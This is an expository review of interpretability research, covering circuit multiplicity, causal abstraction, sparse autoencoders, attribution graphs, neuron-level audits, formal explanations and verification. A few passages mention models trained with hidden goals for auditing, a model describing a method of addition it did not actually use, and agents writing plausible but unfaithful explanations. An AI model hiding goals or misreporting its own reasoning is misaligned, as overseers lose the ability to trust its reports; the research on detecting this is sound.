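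Describing the network at a different level can't reconcile this result with the original clock account, in which attention gives the neurons the point for a + b. That claim is either true or false of a given network. If Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues are right, an explanation supported by weights, activations and targeted removals was right about the circles but wrong about how the network combines them. However, they have not explained why, by Zhong and colleagues' measure, the score of the correct answer depended strongly on a − b in the pizza network and much less in the clock network.

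The choice of description can also determine whether a network looks explicable. Networks that multiply instead of adding seemed to use waves of nearly every frequency. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that one such network, which multiplies modulo 113, has a simple description when each number is relabelled with its logarithm. Modulo 7, for instance, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so their product is 3⁵, which is 5. The network turns multiplication into addition in this way, then uses circles to add. Both descriptions of its weights are accurate, but the method is visible only after the relabelling.

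### Counting the explanations of a tiny network

For *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux and colleagues made networks small enough for a computer to list the possible explanations. One network had two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons and one output. It learned XOR, which is 1 if exactly one input is 1. One algorithm computes XOR as "a or b, but not both", and another as "a without b, or b without a". The two algorithms produce different intermediate results. When both inputs are 1, both intermediate results are 1 in the first algorithm and 0 in the second.

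The team searched in two directions. Starting from the network, they looked for circuits, which are parts of the network that give the right output on their own. They interpreted each neuron in a circuit as a logic gate, such as "and" or "or", that had to fit both its activations and the gates feeding into it. They found 85 perfect circuits with an average of 535.8 interpretations each, or 45,543 in all. Starting from algorithms, they tested two of the 56 they had listed for XOR. They looked for groups of neurons where swapping activations between inputs always had the predicted effect, and found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

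One reason for the large numbers is that XOR has only four possible inputs. A neuron that adds a and b has activations of 0, 1, 1 and 2 on them. With a threshold of 0.5 it computes "or", and with a threshold of 1.5 it computes "and". Both readings fit unless a later neuron is consistent with only one of them. Some of the extra explanations are harmless. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* points out that adding a variable with no effect on the output produces a new circuit that is just as faithful.

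Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the search that started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 in the one that started from algorithms. Preferring the simplest explanation still left more than one. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but only up to four gates. The last few layers of a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones contained 3,209 valid circuits.

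*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect this in language models. The number of possible circuits grows so fast with a model's size that some circuits that share few connections must produce nearly the same output. If the model scores its answer clearly above the alternatives, the small differences in output don't change the answer.

### When any algorithm fits any network

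Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved a more general result about matching networks to algorithms. The map from activations to the algorithm's variables is usually a rotation, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require that. Sutter and colleagues allowed any reversible map and made five assumptions:

1. One could number all the possible inputs 1, 2, 3 and so on, as with texts or digital images.
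2. Different inputs give different activations in every layer.
3. In every layer, each possible output has some activations that would produce it.
4. The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to pair with the algorithm's variables.
5. The network performs the task correctly.

Under these assumptions, every algorithm for the task matches every network that performs it. The max network breaks the second assumption because the inputs (1, 3) and (2, 3) give the same activations. But transformers with random weights almost certainly satisfy it.

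The proof works because the map can perform the algorithm's computation itself. Suppose a network adds three digits, x, y and z, by first computing x + y, and someone claims that it first computes y + z. If the claim were true, taking y + z from a run on (4, 6, 9) and inserting it into a run on (1, 2, 3) would make the network output 1 + 15 = 16. Since the activations identify the inputs, a complicated enough map can effectively calculate 16 from them and return activations that make the network output 16. The claim therefore passes every such test, even though the network never computes y + z.

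Sutter and colleagues also found this in experiments on Pythia, a family of open language models. The models had to complete sentences such as "Juana and Kristi found a mango, and Kristi gave it to" with the right name. The proposed algorithm first records the order in which the names appear. The two smallest models, with 31 and 70 million parameters, never learned the task, yet a flexible map could still align them with the algorithm. For models with random weights, the alignment was perfect at every size. A model with 410 million parameters began to solve the task around step 3,000 of training, but its alignment was almost perfect from the start. A perfect score from such a map is therefore no evidence that the model uses the algorithm.

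### Ways to narrow the choice

One remedy is to restrict the map. Sutter and colleagues recommend linear maps when there is reason to think the network stores the variable linearly. In their experiments, linear maps followed the model's ability much more closely and came near a perfect score only once the model was fully trained. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* reported in 2025 that no one had found a causal variable stored nonlinearly in a pretrained large language model, although small recurrent networks store some variables nonlinearly.

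But *Parasite Features* (2026) shows that even a rotation can find a variable that isn't there. Suppose one activation is −2 or 2 depending on the subject's gender, and nothing later in the network uses it. Another is −1 for a singular subject and 1 for a plural one, and it determines the verb. A rotation can pick out the diagonal between them. Replacing the diagonal coordinate of one singular sentence, (−2, −1), with that of another, (2, −1), gives (0, 1), and the verb becomes plural. Gender then seems to control the verb, though it has no effect on the verb in the network.

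A second remedy is to demand correct predictions for new inputs. When Sutter and colleagues tested their flexible maps on names absent from training, the alignment failed. But the maps worked on new sentences with familiar names, so the new inputs have to differ from the training inputs in a way that matters.

Researchers can also check an explanation against the weights. Zhong and colleagues had run the pizza network's neurons on every possible input to establish that the network doubles the angle. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) explains that the neurons do this by jointly approximating an integral. This kind of explanation takes far more effort, but a wrong one is less likely to pass the check, because it has to account for each step using the network's own weights and can't rely on a map to do the computation.

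Madsen and colleagues cite Méloux and colleagues' results as a reason to build the explanation into training. But in Madsen and colleagues' own language model, doing so determines the explanation only for the final step.

A more relaxed response is to accept several explanations if they make the same predictions. Méloux and colleagues mention that physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics, the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian, which posit different basic quantities but predict the same motions. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, found something similar in five Pythia models. They extracted 75 circuits for copying sequences of tokens (words or parts of words). The circuits differed depending on how common the tokens were, and even between repeated runs. Yet circuits found with rare tokens largely worked for common ones too. In all but the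 smallest model, the connections shared by most of the circuits were enough for at least 99 per cent of the performance. The same tests can detect a real difference in method, as they did in small transformers that used two.

However, circuits are not always interchangeable. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven defensible choices in the analysis and obtained circuits that could not replace one another. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) found that alternative groups of neurons were common when a language model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high. Researchers therefore need to test in each case whether rival explanations are equivalent.

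### Testing where the explanations disagree

The XOR networks are the best place to start because researchers can list so many of the candidate explanations. They would write down what each one predicts if they swap activations between runs, remove a neuron or change a weight. They would then make the changes on which the predictions differ most and discard the explanations that predicted wrongly. If a handful of the 45,543 remained and implied the same edits to the network, the network would have one explanation for practical purposes. If thousands remained with different logic gates, it would make little sense to speak of *the* algorithm in a network. If none remained, logic gates would be the wrong way to describe the network.

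For modular addition, we already know which changes to a network would decide between the clock and pizza explanations. On a 12-hour clock, 12 + 1 and 10 + 3 both give 1. We can run a network on 12 + 1 but replace what attention passes on for one circle with what it passes on for 10 + 3. That circle's score for 1 should stay the same if the network uses the clock method, but fall from 0.97 to 0.26 if it uses the pizza method. The published measurements conflict, so both teams would have to agree in advance on which networks and circles to test and how large a fall would count as evidence for the pizza method.

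## Are large networks simple enough to explain?

Even a correct explanation may be too long for anyone to use. A few sentences about circles describe most of what a modular addition network does, because addition is its only task. A language model with billions of parameters also translates, writes code and recalls facts. Researchers disagree about whether such a model contains structure that people can describe briefly, or only a large collection of special cases.

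### Why there may be no short account

Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, argue that large networks are complex systems, like the weather or a brain. A model can fill a terabyte, and they doubt that anyone can compress its workings into something a person could grasp. They would rather work from the top down, starting with patterns across many neurons. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Christopher Potts of Stanford University describes a similar position, that faithful explanations grow with the complexity of the system until the explanations are useless to us. Potts doesn't accept this position and finds some replies to it persuasive.

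Suppose a network has memorised n random yes-or-no answers. There are 2ⁿ possible lists of answers, but fewer than 2ⁿ⁻²⁰ descriptions shorter than n − 20 bits, so fewer than one list in a million has a description more than 20 bits shorter than the list itself. There is almost certainly no short description of which image gets which label in the networks that Adebayo and colleagues trained on shuffled labels.

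Much of what a language model learns from human text is arbitrary, although the text itself isn't random. No rule yields the name of Chad's capital, so a model that can reproduce a million such facts has to store something for each of them. An explanation of everything the model does therefore can't be short, but it could still consist of simple entries and a few rules for using them, like a dictionary that people can consult without memorising it.

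### Sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders are an attempt to write that dictionary. The method assumes superposition, with only a few internal features active at once. An autoencoder turns a list of activations h into a much longer list z, then tries to rebuild h from it:

z = ReLU(Eh + e) and ĥ = Dz + d

Training chooses the matrices E and D and the constants e and d to minimise

|h − ĥ|² + λ Σ zᵢ.

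The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt activations, and the second pushes most entries of z to zero. Each column of D is a direction in the dictionary. A person or a language model then reads the texts for which an entry is largest and labels the entry, for example as "legal language".

In *Methodological disaster zone*, Potts calls the intuition behind the method fairly clear and precise, but points to its poor results on AxBench, a benchmark that Potts and colleagues published in 2025. One task was to detect whether a text contains a given concept. Autoencoders scored about 0.70 on average, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A much simpler method scored 0.94. It subtracts the average activations for texts without the concept from those for texts with it, and uses the result as a direction. Another task was to steer a model towards a concept. Autoencoders averaged about 0.17 out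 of 2, while asking for the concept in the prompt averaged 0.89.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported a similar negative result in March 2025. A linear probe trained on raw activations detected harmful requests almost perfectly, even in kinds of text absent from its training data. A probe limited to one entry of the autoencoder's dictionary could not fit even the training data. With about 20 entries it could, but it did clearly worse than the ordinary probe on unfamiliar text. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) compared the two approaches on 113 data sets and found no consistent advantage for autoencoders, even where labelled examples were scarce or partly wrong. According to podcast notes titled *The First Mechanistic Interpretability Frontier Lab*, Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability tools, had the same problem when detecting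 hallucinations, harmful intent and personal data.

These contests favour probes, because someone has already decided what to look for and collected labelled examples of it. An autoencoder needs no labels, so it might still find something that nobody thought to look for. A more damaging problem is how much the dictionary leaves out. When the rebuilt activations replace the real ones at a single layer, the language model typically predicts text only as well as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computation (Bushnaq, 2024, *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*). This can be easy to miss in published loss figures, because a rise from 1.5 to 2.0 is far worse than one from 4.5 to 5.0. Tracing a mechanism through the whole model requires autoencoders at many layers, which may lose still more.

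### The pragmatic turn

In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Google DeepMind's interpretability team said it had moved away from ambitious reverse engineering over the previous year. It now picks problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI and measures its progress on test tasks. For example, researchers could train a model to have a hidden goal and test whether auditors are better at finding it with an interpretability tool than by just reading the model's answers.

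The team had tried the alternative for years, so its change of course is evidence about which research is productive. It is weaker evidence about whether complete explanations of the networks exist. A team could reasonably give up on complete explanations because current tools are poor, because time is short, or because such explanations don't exist, and only the last reason would support Hendrycks and Hiscott.

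### Attribution graphs

Anthropic meanwhile extended the dictionary approach from single layers to whole computations. An attribution graph shows how internal features influence one another, and finally the output, on one prompt. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, used such graphs to study Claude 3.5 Haiku. The method has four steps:

1. Train a replacement for the model's ordinary neurons. It reads the activations at each layer, finds a few active internal features, and uses them to predict what the neurons will contribute to that layer and later ones.
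2. Run the original model on the prompt. Record where its attention heads look and how far the replacement's predictions are off, and hold both fixed.
3. Calculate how much each internal feature contributes to each later one. With attention fixed, this is just its activation times a weight.
4. Delete the weak connections and group internal features with similar meanings by hand.

The researchers then tested the graph by changing internal features in the original model. Asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model activated features for Texas and then for Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, the answer became Sacramento. In a rhyming couplet, features for "rabbit" as the last word were active before the model began the second line. When the researchers suppressed them, the model wrote a line ending in "habit". To add 36 and 59, it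 used one path to estimate the sum and another to find its last digit. But when asked how it had added them, it described the school method of carrying the one.

These are real mechanisms in a commercial model, and a paragraph is enough to explain each one. But the researchers got satisfying insight from only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published examples are the successes. Understanding one graph took hours, even for a prompt of a few dozen words. In a smaller model with 18 layers, the replacement predicted the same next token as the original only about half the time. Adding the recorded errors corrects the totals, but nobody can say what those errors mean. The graphs also don't explain why an attention head attends to particular tokens, which may be the most important step in some computations.

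### The claim that networks are already clean

Nick Cammarata, who works at Goodfire and was previously at OpenAI, thinks researchers were wrong to give up on neurons. In the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that a network's own neurons are its natural building blocks. If so, researchers don't need to train a second model to untangle them. Cammarata calls the essay informal and its thesis a working hypothesis.

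The case begins with old evidence, some of which Cammarata helped produce. Researchers call a neuron polysemantic if it seems to respond to several unrelated things. The most famous example, from an early image classifier called InceptionV1, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarizing an article in MIT Technology Review, reports a new interpretation in which the neuron detects a V shape common to both. This interpretation is easy to test because, if it is right, the neuron should also respond to suitable V shapes on other objects.

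A second example seemed to show superposition. In 2019 Cammarata and Chris Olah found a car detector whose output spread into several neurons for dogs. They took this to mean that the network was storing the car feature in the dog neurons for a later layer to recover. Cammarata now says that no later neuron uses that combination, and knows of no second published circuit with the required structure. This is a good objection to the example, but not to superposition in general. The network that stored five internal features as a pentagon did pack unrelated features together, so the dispute is over how often large networks do this.

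Cammarata then retrained InceptionV1 with design improvements that other engineers had since introduced to help deep layers learn. The original had almost no interpretable neurons in its last layer. In the improved version, which had the same size and training data, between 99 and 100 per cent were easily interpretable. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes remained broadly interpretable. In a small version, a single neuron might respond to many kinds of car, while a larger one had separate neurons for particular kinds. If the small network were using superposition, one would expect a neuron to respond to both cars and something unrelated.

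The comparison is informative because it holds size and data constant, but it is also a favourable case. The last layer feeds into scores for a thousand named kinds of object, so training pushes its neurons towards categories that people already have words for. A language model has no such list.

Cammarata attributes most of the remaining untidiness in language models to what the essay calls recursive generalization. During training, a neuron acquires new meanings related to those it already has. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". If you look at the neuron only at the end of training, its two main uses look unrelated.

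This hypothesis risks explaining too much, because an imaginative person can link almost any two ideas through a third. But it can be tested with copies of the model saved at different stages of training. If "diy" was the bridge, the neuron should respond to it before it responds to the full phrase. Cammarata reports watching neurons grow in this way. A fair count should also include neurons whose meanings appeared with no bridge between them.

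### How Goodfire judged the neurons

In many current language models, a neuron's activation is the product of two numbers, so it can be strongly negative as well as strongly positive:

activation = SiLU(g) × u,

where g and u are different weighted sums of the neuron's inputs, and SiLU is a smooth relative of the ReLU. If g is 2, SiLU(g) is about 1.76. The activation is then 5.3 when u is 3, and −5.3 when u is −3. Each sign is called a pole, and the two poles can have different jobs.

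In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model, Cammarata estimates that about 90 per cent of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent are not yet understood. Cammarata warns against treating these percentages as precise. They depend on how weak an activation must be to be ignored, and on what counts as one job. For example, one neuron's strong activations concern the *Titanic*, while its weak ones include sea voyages and steam engines. An automatic tool also assigned this neuron unrelated jobs, because it used only the preceding text and did not detect that the neuron often predicts the word "boat".

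Earlier audits produced much lower figures. In a 2023 Anthropic study of a small model, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability. That year, an OpenAI project that Cammarata had started found about 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. The models, tools and standards have all changed since then, so we can't tell how much of the rise to 90 per cent is due to the networks themselves.

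*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the companion paper from Goodfire, replaced some of these judgements with measurements on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. In this mixture-of-experts model, a router sends each token to a few groups of neurons, called experts, and leaves the others idle. Setting the weakest 92.2 per cent of activations in the chosen experts to zero raised the loss by only 2.9 per cent. If loss falls with computation to the power of 0.05, as in the earlier scaling-law example, that is like dividing the training computation by 1.8. The model does get worse, but by far less than Bushnaq estimated for an autoencoder at a single layer.

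The team then had AI agents investigate neurons and describe them in plain language. Another model used each description to judge whether the neuron would respond to a passage, and was right 95 per cent of the time when the alternative was random text. This is an easy test, since random text rarely resembles what a specialised neuron detects. Suppose a neuron responds to one passage in a thousand, and the model is right 95 per cent of the time both for passages that trigger the neuron and for those that don't. Among a thousand ordinary passages, the model will probably pick out the right one, along with about 50 wrong ones.

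A harder test was to predict the neuron's activation token by token. Tigges and colleagues replaced a neuron's strong activations with the predicted ones, which undid 73 per cent of the repairable damage caused by removing them. If the removal raised the loss by 0.1, all of it repairable, the predicted activations would reduce that rise to 0.027. They also wrote texts that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of ten billion tokens, which is good evidence that the descriptions do more than summarise known examples. They accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

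### Fellows at Anthropic look at outputs

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, reached a similar conclusion by examining both what activates a neuron and what it adds to the model's output. A neuron always adds the same list of numbers, multiplied by its activation. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B is active both for the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and for John, the author of the fourth Gospel. Its inputs seem unrelated, but in both cases its output makes "John" more likely. The automatic description of when this neuron is active didn't mention John.

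In the sampled cases, neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1 per cent of the time or less. Changing a fact usually required changing many neurons, but most of those neurons represented concepts related to the fact. These results independently support Cammarata's view that the mixtures aren't arbitrary. They also change the claim slightly, because a neuron can have a simple output and still be active in many situations.

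Shone and Dunlap (2026) used neurons for practical tasks in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*. Selected neurons detected harmful text better than a keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples, much as autoencoders had. But the neurons steered models about as well as trained methods did, and they helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in models that had received further training.

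### Larger models use more neurons

In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, the blogger inneratom-ai (2026) extended Goodfire's sparsity test to 23 open models. The test measured how many neurons a model must keep on each token for its loss to rise by no more than 2.9 per cent. In all four families of ordinary models, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9 to 21.5 per cent, but the total number of neurons grew 36-fold, so the number needed still rose.

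| Family | Parameters, smallest to largest | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

The largest Gemma 3 model uses 286,000 neurons for a single token. Reading a description of each one, at one per second, would take 79 hours. If 3 per cent of the neurons had no good description, more than 8,000 would be left unexplained. An account of any one output can therefore be very incomplete even when a high percentage of neurons are labelled.

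The post also qualifies Goodfire's figure of 7.8 per cent. Tigges and colleagues left one expert untouched because it is active on every token. With that expert included, their rule keeps about 18 per cent of the active neurons. Ranking all the neurons together would reduce this to 12 per cent at the same loss. In two other mixture-of-experts models, much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from the router, which had already sorted the tokens. inneratom-ai has not yet checked whether this happens in the model Goodfire studied.

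This is consistent with Cammarata's main claim, which is about what neurons mean, not how many there are. But it supports part of the sceptics' case, because the explanation of a single output seems to get longer as models grow, even if every line is readable.

### From labels to behaviour

The essay drew attention well outside the field. Landymore (2026) reports in *Explosive Document Claims That AI Is Not What We Think* that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was among those who praised it. OpenAI had also discussed buying or partnering with Goodfire, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*.

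Specialists were less enthusiastic. According to *Media Monitor*, Potts regards the essay as little more than a hunch that makes none of the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton of ARC wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01 per cent of how the best models work, and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but did not think it significantly changed the big picture. Cammarata conceded that some readers had taken the claims too far and that how much combinations of neurons matter is still an open question.

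Cammarata's 90 per cent and Hilton's 0.01 per cent can both be right because they measure different things. The first is the share of neuron poles with one main job. ARC's standard, as applied to its AlgZoo networks, is to calculate behaviour from the weights. A network can do very well by the first standard and badly by ARC's.

The max network shows why. The labels "b is positive", "b is negative" and "a exceeds b" describe its three neurons perfectly. Changing one sign in the last step makes the output ReLU(b) + ReLU(−b) + ReLU(a − b). The labels are as accurate as before, but at (2, −1) the output is 4 instead of 2. Predicting the output therefore requires knowing how the neurons combine. This takes one line of arithmetic for three neurons, but when 286,000 neurons all have slightly inexact labels, the errors may cancel or add up, and the accuracy of individual labels doesn't determine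 which.

Labels for neurons also leave out attention, so they explain only part of a network. Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*, an interview with Goodfire's chief technology officer, Dan Balsam, describes neurons as already fairly sparse and tractable. But Balsam expects researchers to need separate tools for attention and for the activations that pass between layers.

### When AI agents do the reading

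The sceptics assume that a person has to take in the explanation. AI agents weaken that assumption, since they can read 286,000 descriptions without getting tired. They already wrote the descriptions for Tigges and colleagues, and Shone and Dunlap used a Claude agent to select neurons. Cammarata also wants agents to run many experiments on neurons and circuits.

This could make long explanations usable, as ARC hopes to do with explanations that only an algorithm reads. A person could ask why a model refused a request and get a short answer drawn from thousands of entries. But that person would depend on the agent to choose the right entries, and an agent can produce a plausible story as easily as a faithful one. If one language model writes the descriptions and another grades them, the grader may also reward mistakes that both models make. The safest way to grade descriptions is to test them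 on the network itself, as Tigges and colleagues did when they put predicted activations back into the network and measured the loss.

### Rebuilding a model from its descriptions

That test could be extended from single neurons to a whole model. Agents would describe every neuron in several models of increasing size, and the researchers would freeze the descriptions. A program would predict all the activations from the descriptions and the text, while the model kept its own attention and output weights. Like Bushnaq, the researchers would convert the resulting loss into the computation needed to train a model to the same loss from scratch. As a control, they would repeat the procedure with the descriptions shuffled among the neurons.

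The choice of test texts matters as much as the score. The forum post *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) argues that an explanation should predict what a model does in new situations better than reading the prompt does. It suggests testing on nonsense text, patterns that the model can learn only from the prompt, and attempts to trick the model into breaking its rules. Descriptions based on ordinary web pages could fail all of these tests and still score well on other web pages.

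If the rebuilt models lost little on such texts, the researchers could compare the total length of the descriptions with the number of parameters. If the length grew much more slowly than the number of parameters, that would mean large networks contain structure people had missed. If it grew just as fast, Cammarata would be right about individual neurons, but the sceptics would be right about whole networks. The rebuilt models might instead fail even though each neuron passed on its own, in which case the explanation would be missing how neurons combine. Nobody has announced an experiment on this scale, but inneratom-ai is preparing a labelling study to test the 90 per cent figure.

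## Can an explanation be proved?

A model rebuilt from descriptions of its neurons could match the original on every test text and still differ on the next one. A proof also covers untested inputs. For the max network, the proof takes two lines of algebra. For trained networks, most proofs so far cover a single decision and similar inputs, and the few that cover a whole model are for very small models.

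### Inputs that guarantee a decision

An abductive explanation is a smallest set of input values that guarantees the model's decision whatever the other inputs are. "Smallest" means that dropping any one of the values would break the guarantee. If v is the input we want to explain, a set S of its values is sufficient when

decision(x) = decision(v) for every possible input x that agrees with v on S.

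Suppose both inputs of the max network, a and b, lie between 0 and 3, and the decision is whether the output is at least 2. When a = 2 and b = 1, the output is 2, so the decision is yes. Fixing a = 2 guarantees this decision for every b, because the larger of 2 and b can't be less than 2. Fixing only b = 1 doesn't guarantee it, since a could be 0 and the output would then be 1. The only abductive explanation is therefore a = 2.

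A different decision about the same input can need a different explanation. If approval requires an output of 3, the network refuses the applicant at (2, 1). Neither rating alone guarantees the refusal, because the other might be 3, so the abductive explanation contains both. *Explainability is Not a Game* (Marques-Silva and Huang, 2024) pairs this with the contrastive explanation, a smallest set of inputs that can change the decision if they are free to vary. The refusal has two of these, a alone and b alone. The applicant would probably prefer to hear them, while an auditor may care more about what guarantees a refusal.

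To find an abductive explanation, a program starts with every input fixed at its actual value. It frees one input and searches for values of the free inputs that would change the decision. If there are none, the input stays free; otherwise the program fixes it again. Once the program has tried every input, those still fixed form an abductive explanation. When there are several explanations, the order in which the program tries the inputs can determine which one it finds. At (2.5, 2.2), either value alone guarantees an output of at least 2, so a program that frees b first returns a = 2.5, and one that frees a first returns b = 2.2.

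Each search is run by a solver, a program that looks for values satisfying a logical formula. The formula describes the whole network, and every ReLU adds two cases to check, one where it passes its input and one where it blocks it. In the max network b is never negative here, so only ReLU(a − b) needs both cases checked. Each further undecided neuron can double the number of combinations. Good solvers rule out many combinations at once, but the running time can still rise steeply with every layer, and a photograph with 3,072 input features needs 3,072 searches.

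### When the deciding input scores zero

Marques-Silva and Huang use abductive explanations to attack SHAP. They call an input irrelevant if it appears in no abductive explanation of the decision, and show that SHAP can score irrelevant inputs above relevant ones. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2025), in *Towards Trustable SHAP Scores*, give an example with only four possible inputs:

| x₁ | x₂ | Output |
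|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

At (1, 1) the output is 1, and x₁ = 1 guarantees it whatever x₂ is. SHAP uses averages over the unknown inputs. The average output is 0.75 if we know neither input, 1 if we know x₁, 1.25 if we know x₂, and 1 if we know both. Learning x₁ first adds 0.25 and learning it second subtracts 0.25, so its score is 0. Learning x₂ adds 0.5 or nothing, so its score is 0.25. The input that decides the output gets nothing, and the irrelevant one gets all the credit. (The paper ignores changes in the output of up to 0.5, which by its own definition would make x₂ = 1 sufficient as well. The example works if every change counts.)

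Scores can also change for reasons unrelated to the person concerned. In an example from Marques-Silva and Huang, a college's model predicts one extracurricular activity for every honours student. For an honours science student from a city, SHAP gives honours status a score of zero and attributes the prediction to the student's home and subject instead. If the model's predictions for arts students without honours fall from 4 and 7 activities to 2 and 3, SHAP then ranks honours status as the most important input, although the predictions for honours students have not changed.

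SHAP's arithmetic is correct in these examples, but the scores mislead anyone who takes zero to mean "no influence". The word "irrelevant" can mislead too. If x₁ were 0, changing x₂ would move the output by 2, and a user who wants to predict the model's output for other inputs would need to know that.

Létoffé and colleagues propose corrected scores that keep Shapley's formula but replace the average output. They set v(S) to 1 if the values in S guarantee the decision, and to 0 if they don't. In the example, x₁ then scores 1 and x₂ scores 0. They prove that an input's corrected score is zero exactly when the input is irrelevant. For certain logical circuits, computers can calculate ordinary SHAP scores quickly, but calculating the corrected ones is NP-hard, which means that no known method is fast in every case.

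Their alternative, which takes less computation, runs the usual SHAP software on a model that outputs 1 for "same decision" and 0 for "different decision". On six small decision trees with 112 possible inputs in all, ordinary SHAP ranked an irrelevant feature above a relevant one 43 times, and the modified version never did. The trees came from earlier work on SHAP's failures, and the modified version has no general guarantee.

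### Explaining a whole region

The explanation a = 2 covers only inputs where a is exactly 2. *Space Explanations of Neural Network Classification* (Labbaf, Kolárik and colleagues, 2025) gives conditions that cover a whole region of inputs. A solver first proves that the network can give only one classification at a particular input. Craig interpolation then extracts from the proof a looser condition on the inputs that still guarantees the same classification.

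A proof can establish more than the claim it was written for. For example, the max network outputs b + ReLU(a − b). Since ReLU(z) is never less than z, the output is at least b + (a − b) = a, which is 2 here. The argument also holds for any larger a, and for any b because b cancels, so it proves that the output is at least 2 whenever a ≥ 2.

Such conditions can also relate inputs to each other. For example, a network might report which of two numbers, a and b, is larger. When a = 2 and b = 1, an abductive explanation needs both values, whereas the condition a > b covers every input with the same answer. Similarly, the useful condition in a medical network may combine age and cholesterol.

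For a network with 50 hidden neurons that estimates heart attack risk from 13 medical inputs, an explanation took one search and 0.04 seconds, while an abductive explanation took 13 searches and 0.08 seconds. For images of digits, with 784 inputs and 200 hidden neurons, the time rose to about 10 seconds. The explanations for the medical network contained 51 inequalities on average. Reducing each explanation to about four inequalities took 17 seconds, and the same reduction ran out of time on the larger networks.

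Depth caused more trouble than width. *Neuron Activation-based Computation of Logical Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (Kolárik, Labbaf and colleagues, 2026) reports that the original method never finished on networks with more than four hidden layers. The new version can fix chosen neurons in the state, passing or blocking, that they have for the input being explained, so the search doesn't have to consider both states. It adds the fixed states to the explanation as conditions, so the guarantee remains correct. To choose the neurons, the program finds a slightly altered input that gets a different decision, then fixes the neurons whose state is the same for both inputs.

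Kolárik and colleagues tested networks with up to 14 layers of 50 neurons, with limits of 5 to 15 minutes per explanation. Some versions of the method ran out of time on the deepest networks, and more did with 200 neurons per layer. On the heart attack networks, explanations made by fixing every neuron always covered at least as much as those made without this restriction. One would expect them to cover less, because fixing every neuron confines an explanation to one activation pattern, like the rules that Woods and colleagues extract. Kolárik and colleagues think the interpolation generalises more easily from the simpler formulas that result.

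These explanations are certain, but they can take up megabytes. Other programs can turn them into something a person can use, such as a picture of how far each pixel could darken without changing the decision, though the viewer still has to trust the computer for the rest.

### Passing bounds through the layers

Neural network verification starts from a property that someone wants to guarantee, for example that the max network's output never exceeds 3 when both inputs lie between 0 and 3. The simplest method passes a range through each layer. ReLU(b) and ReLU(a − b) are each at most 3, so the output is at most 6. This bound is correct but too loose, because it combines b = 3 in one neuron with b = 0 in the other.

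Better verifiers keep track of how each neuron depends on the inputs. If a neuron's total z lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive, then

ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

Here z = a − b lies between −3 and 3, so ReLU(a − b) is at most (a − b + 3)/2. The output is then at most (a + b + 3)/2, which is never more than 4.5. When the bound is too loose, the verifier splits the problem into cases. If a is at least b, the neuron outputs a − b and the network outputs a. Otherwise the network outputs b. Neither exceeds 3, which completes the proof. This method, called branch and bound, avoids checking most of the possible cases, but in the worst case every undecided neuron still doubles the work.

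Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that 13 programs competed on 3,618 such problems in July 2026. The winner, α,β-CROWN, relies on these two techniques. The networks ranged from about 100 parameters to 138 million, and Kimi K3 is about 20,000 times larger than the largest of them. The largest network was the same size a year earlier, when Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) ranked seven programs in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*.

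The size of the 138-million-parameter network overstates what verifiers can do. That network, an image classifier, appears in only 18 problems, and some of those change a single pixel. Another set of problems uses two vision transformers that classify images. Each has fewer than 80,000 parameters, and their designers replaced layer normalisation with something simpler to make verification easier. Problems about text use a network of about 4,000 parameters that reads 30 numbers summarising a sentence. The proof does not cover the language model that produces those numbers.

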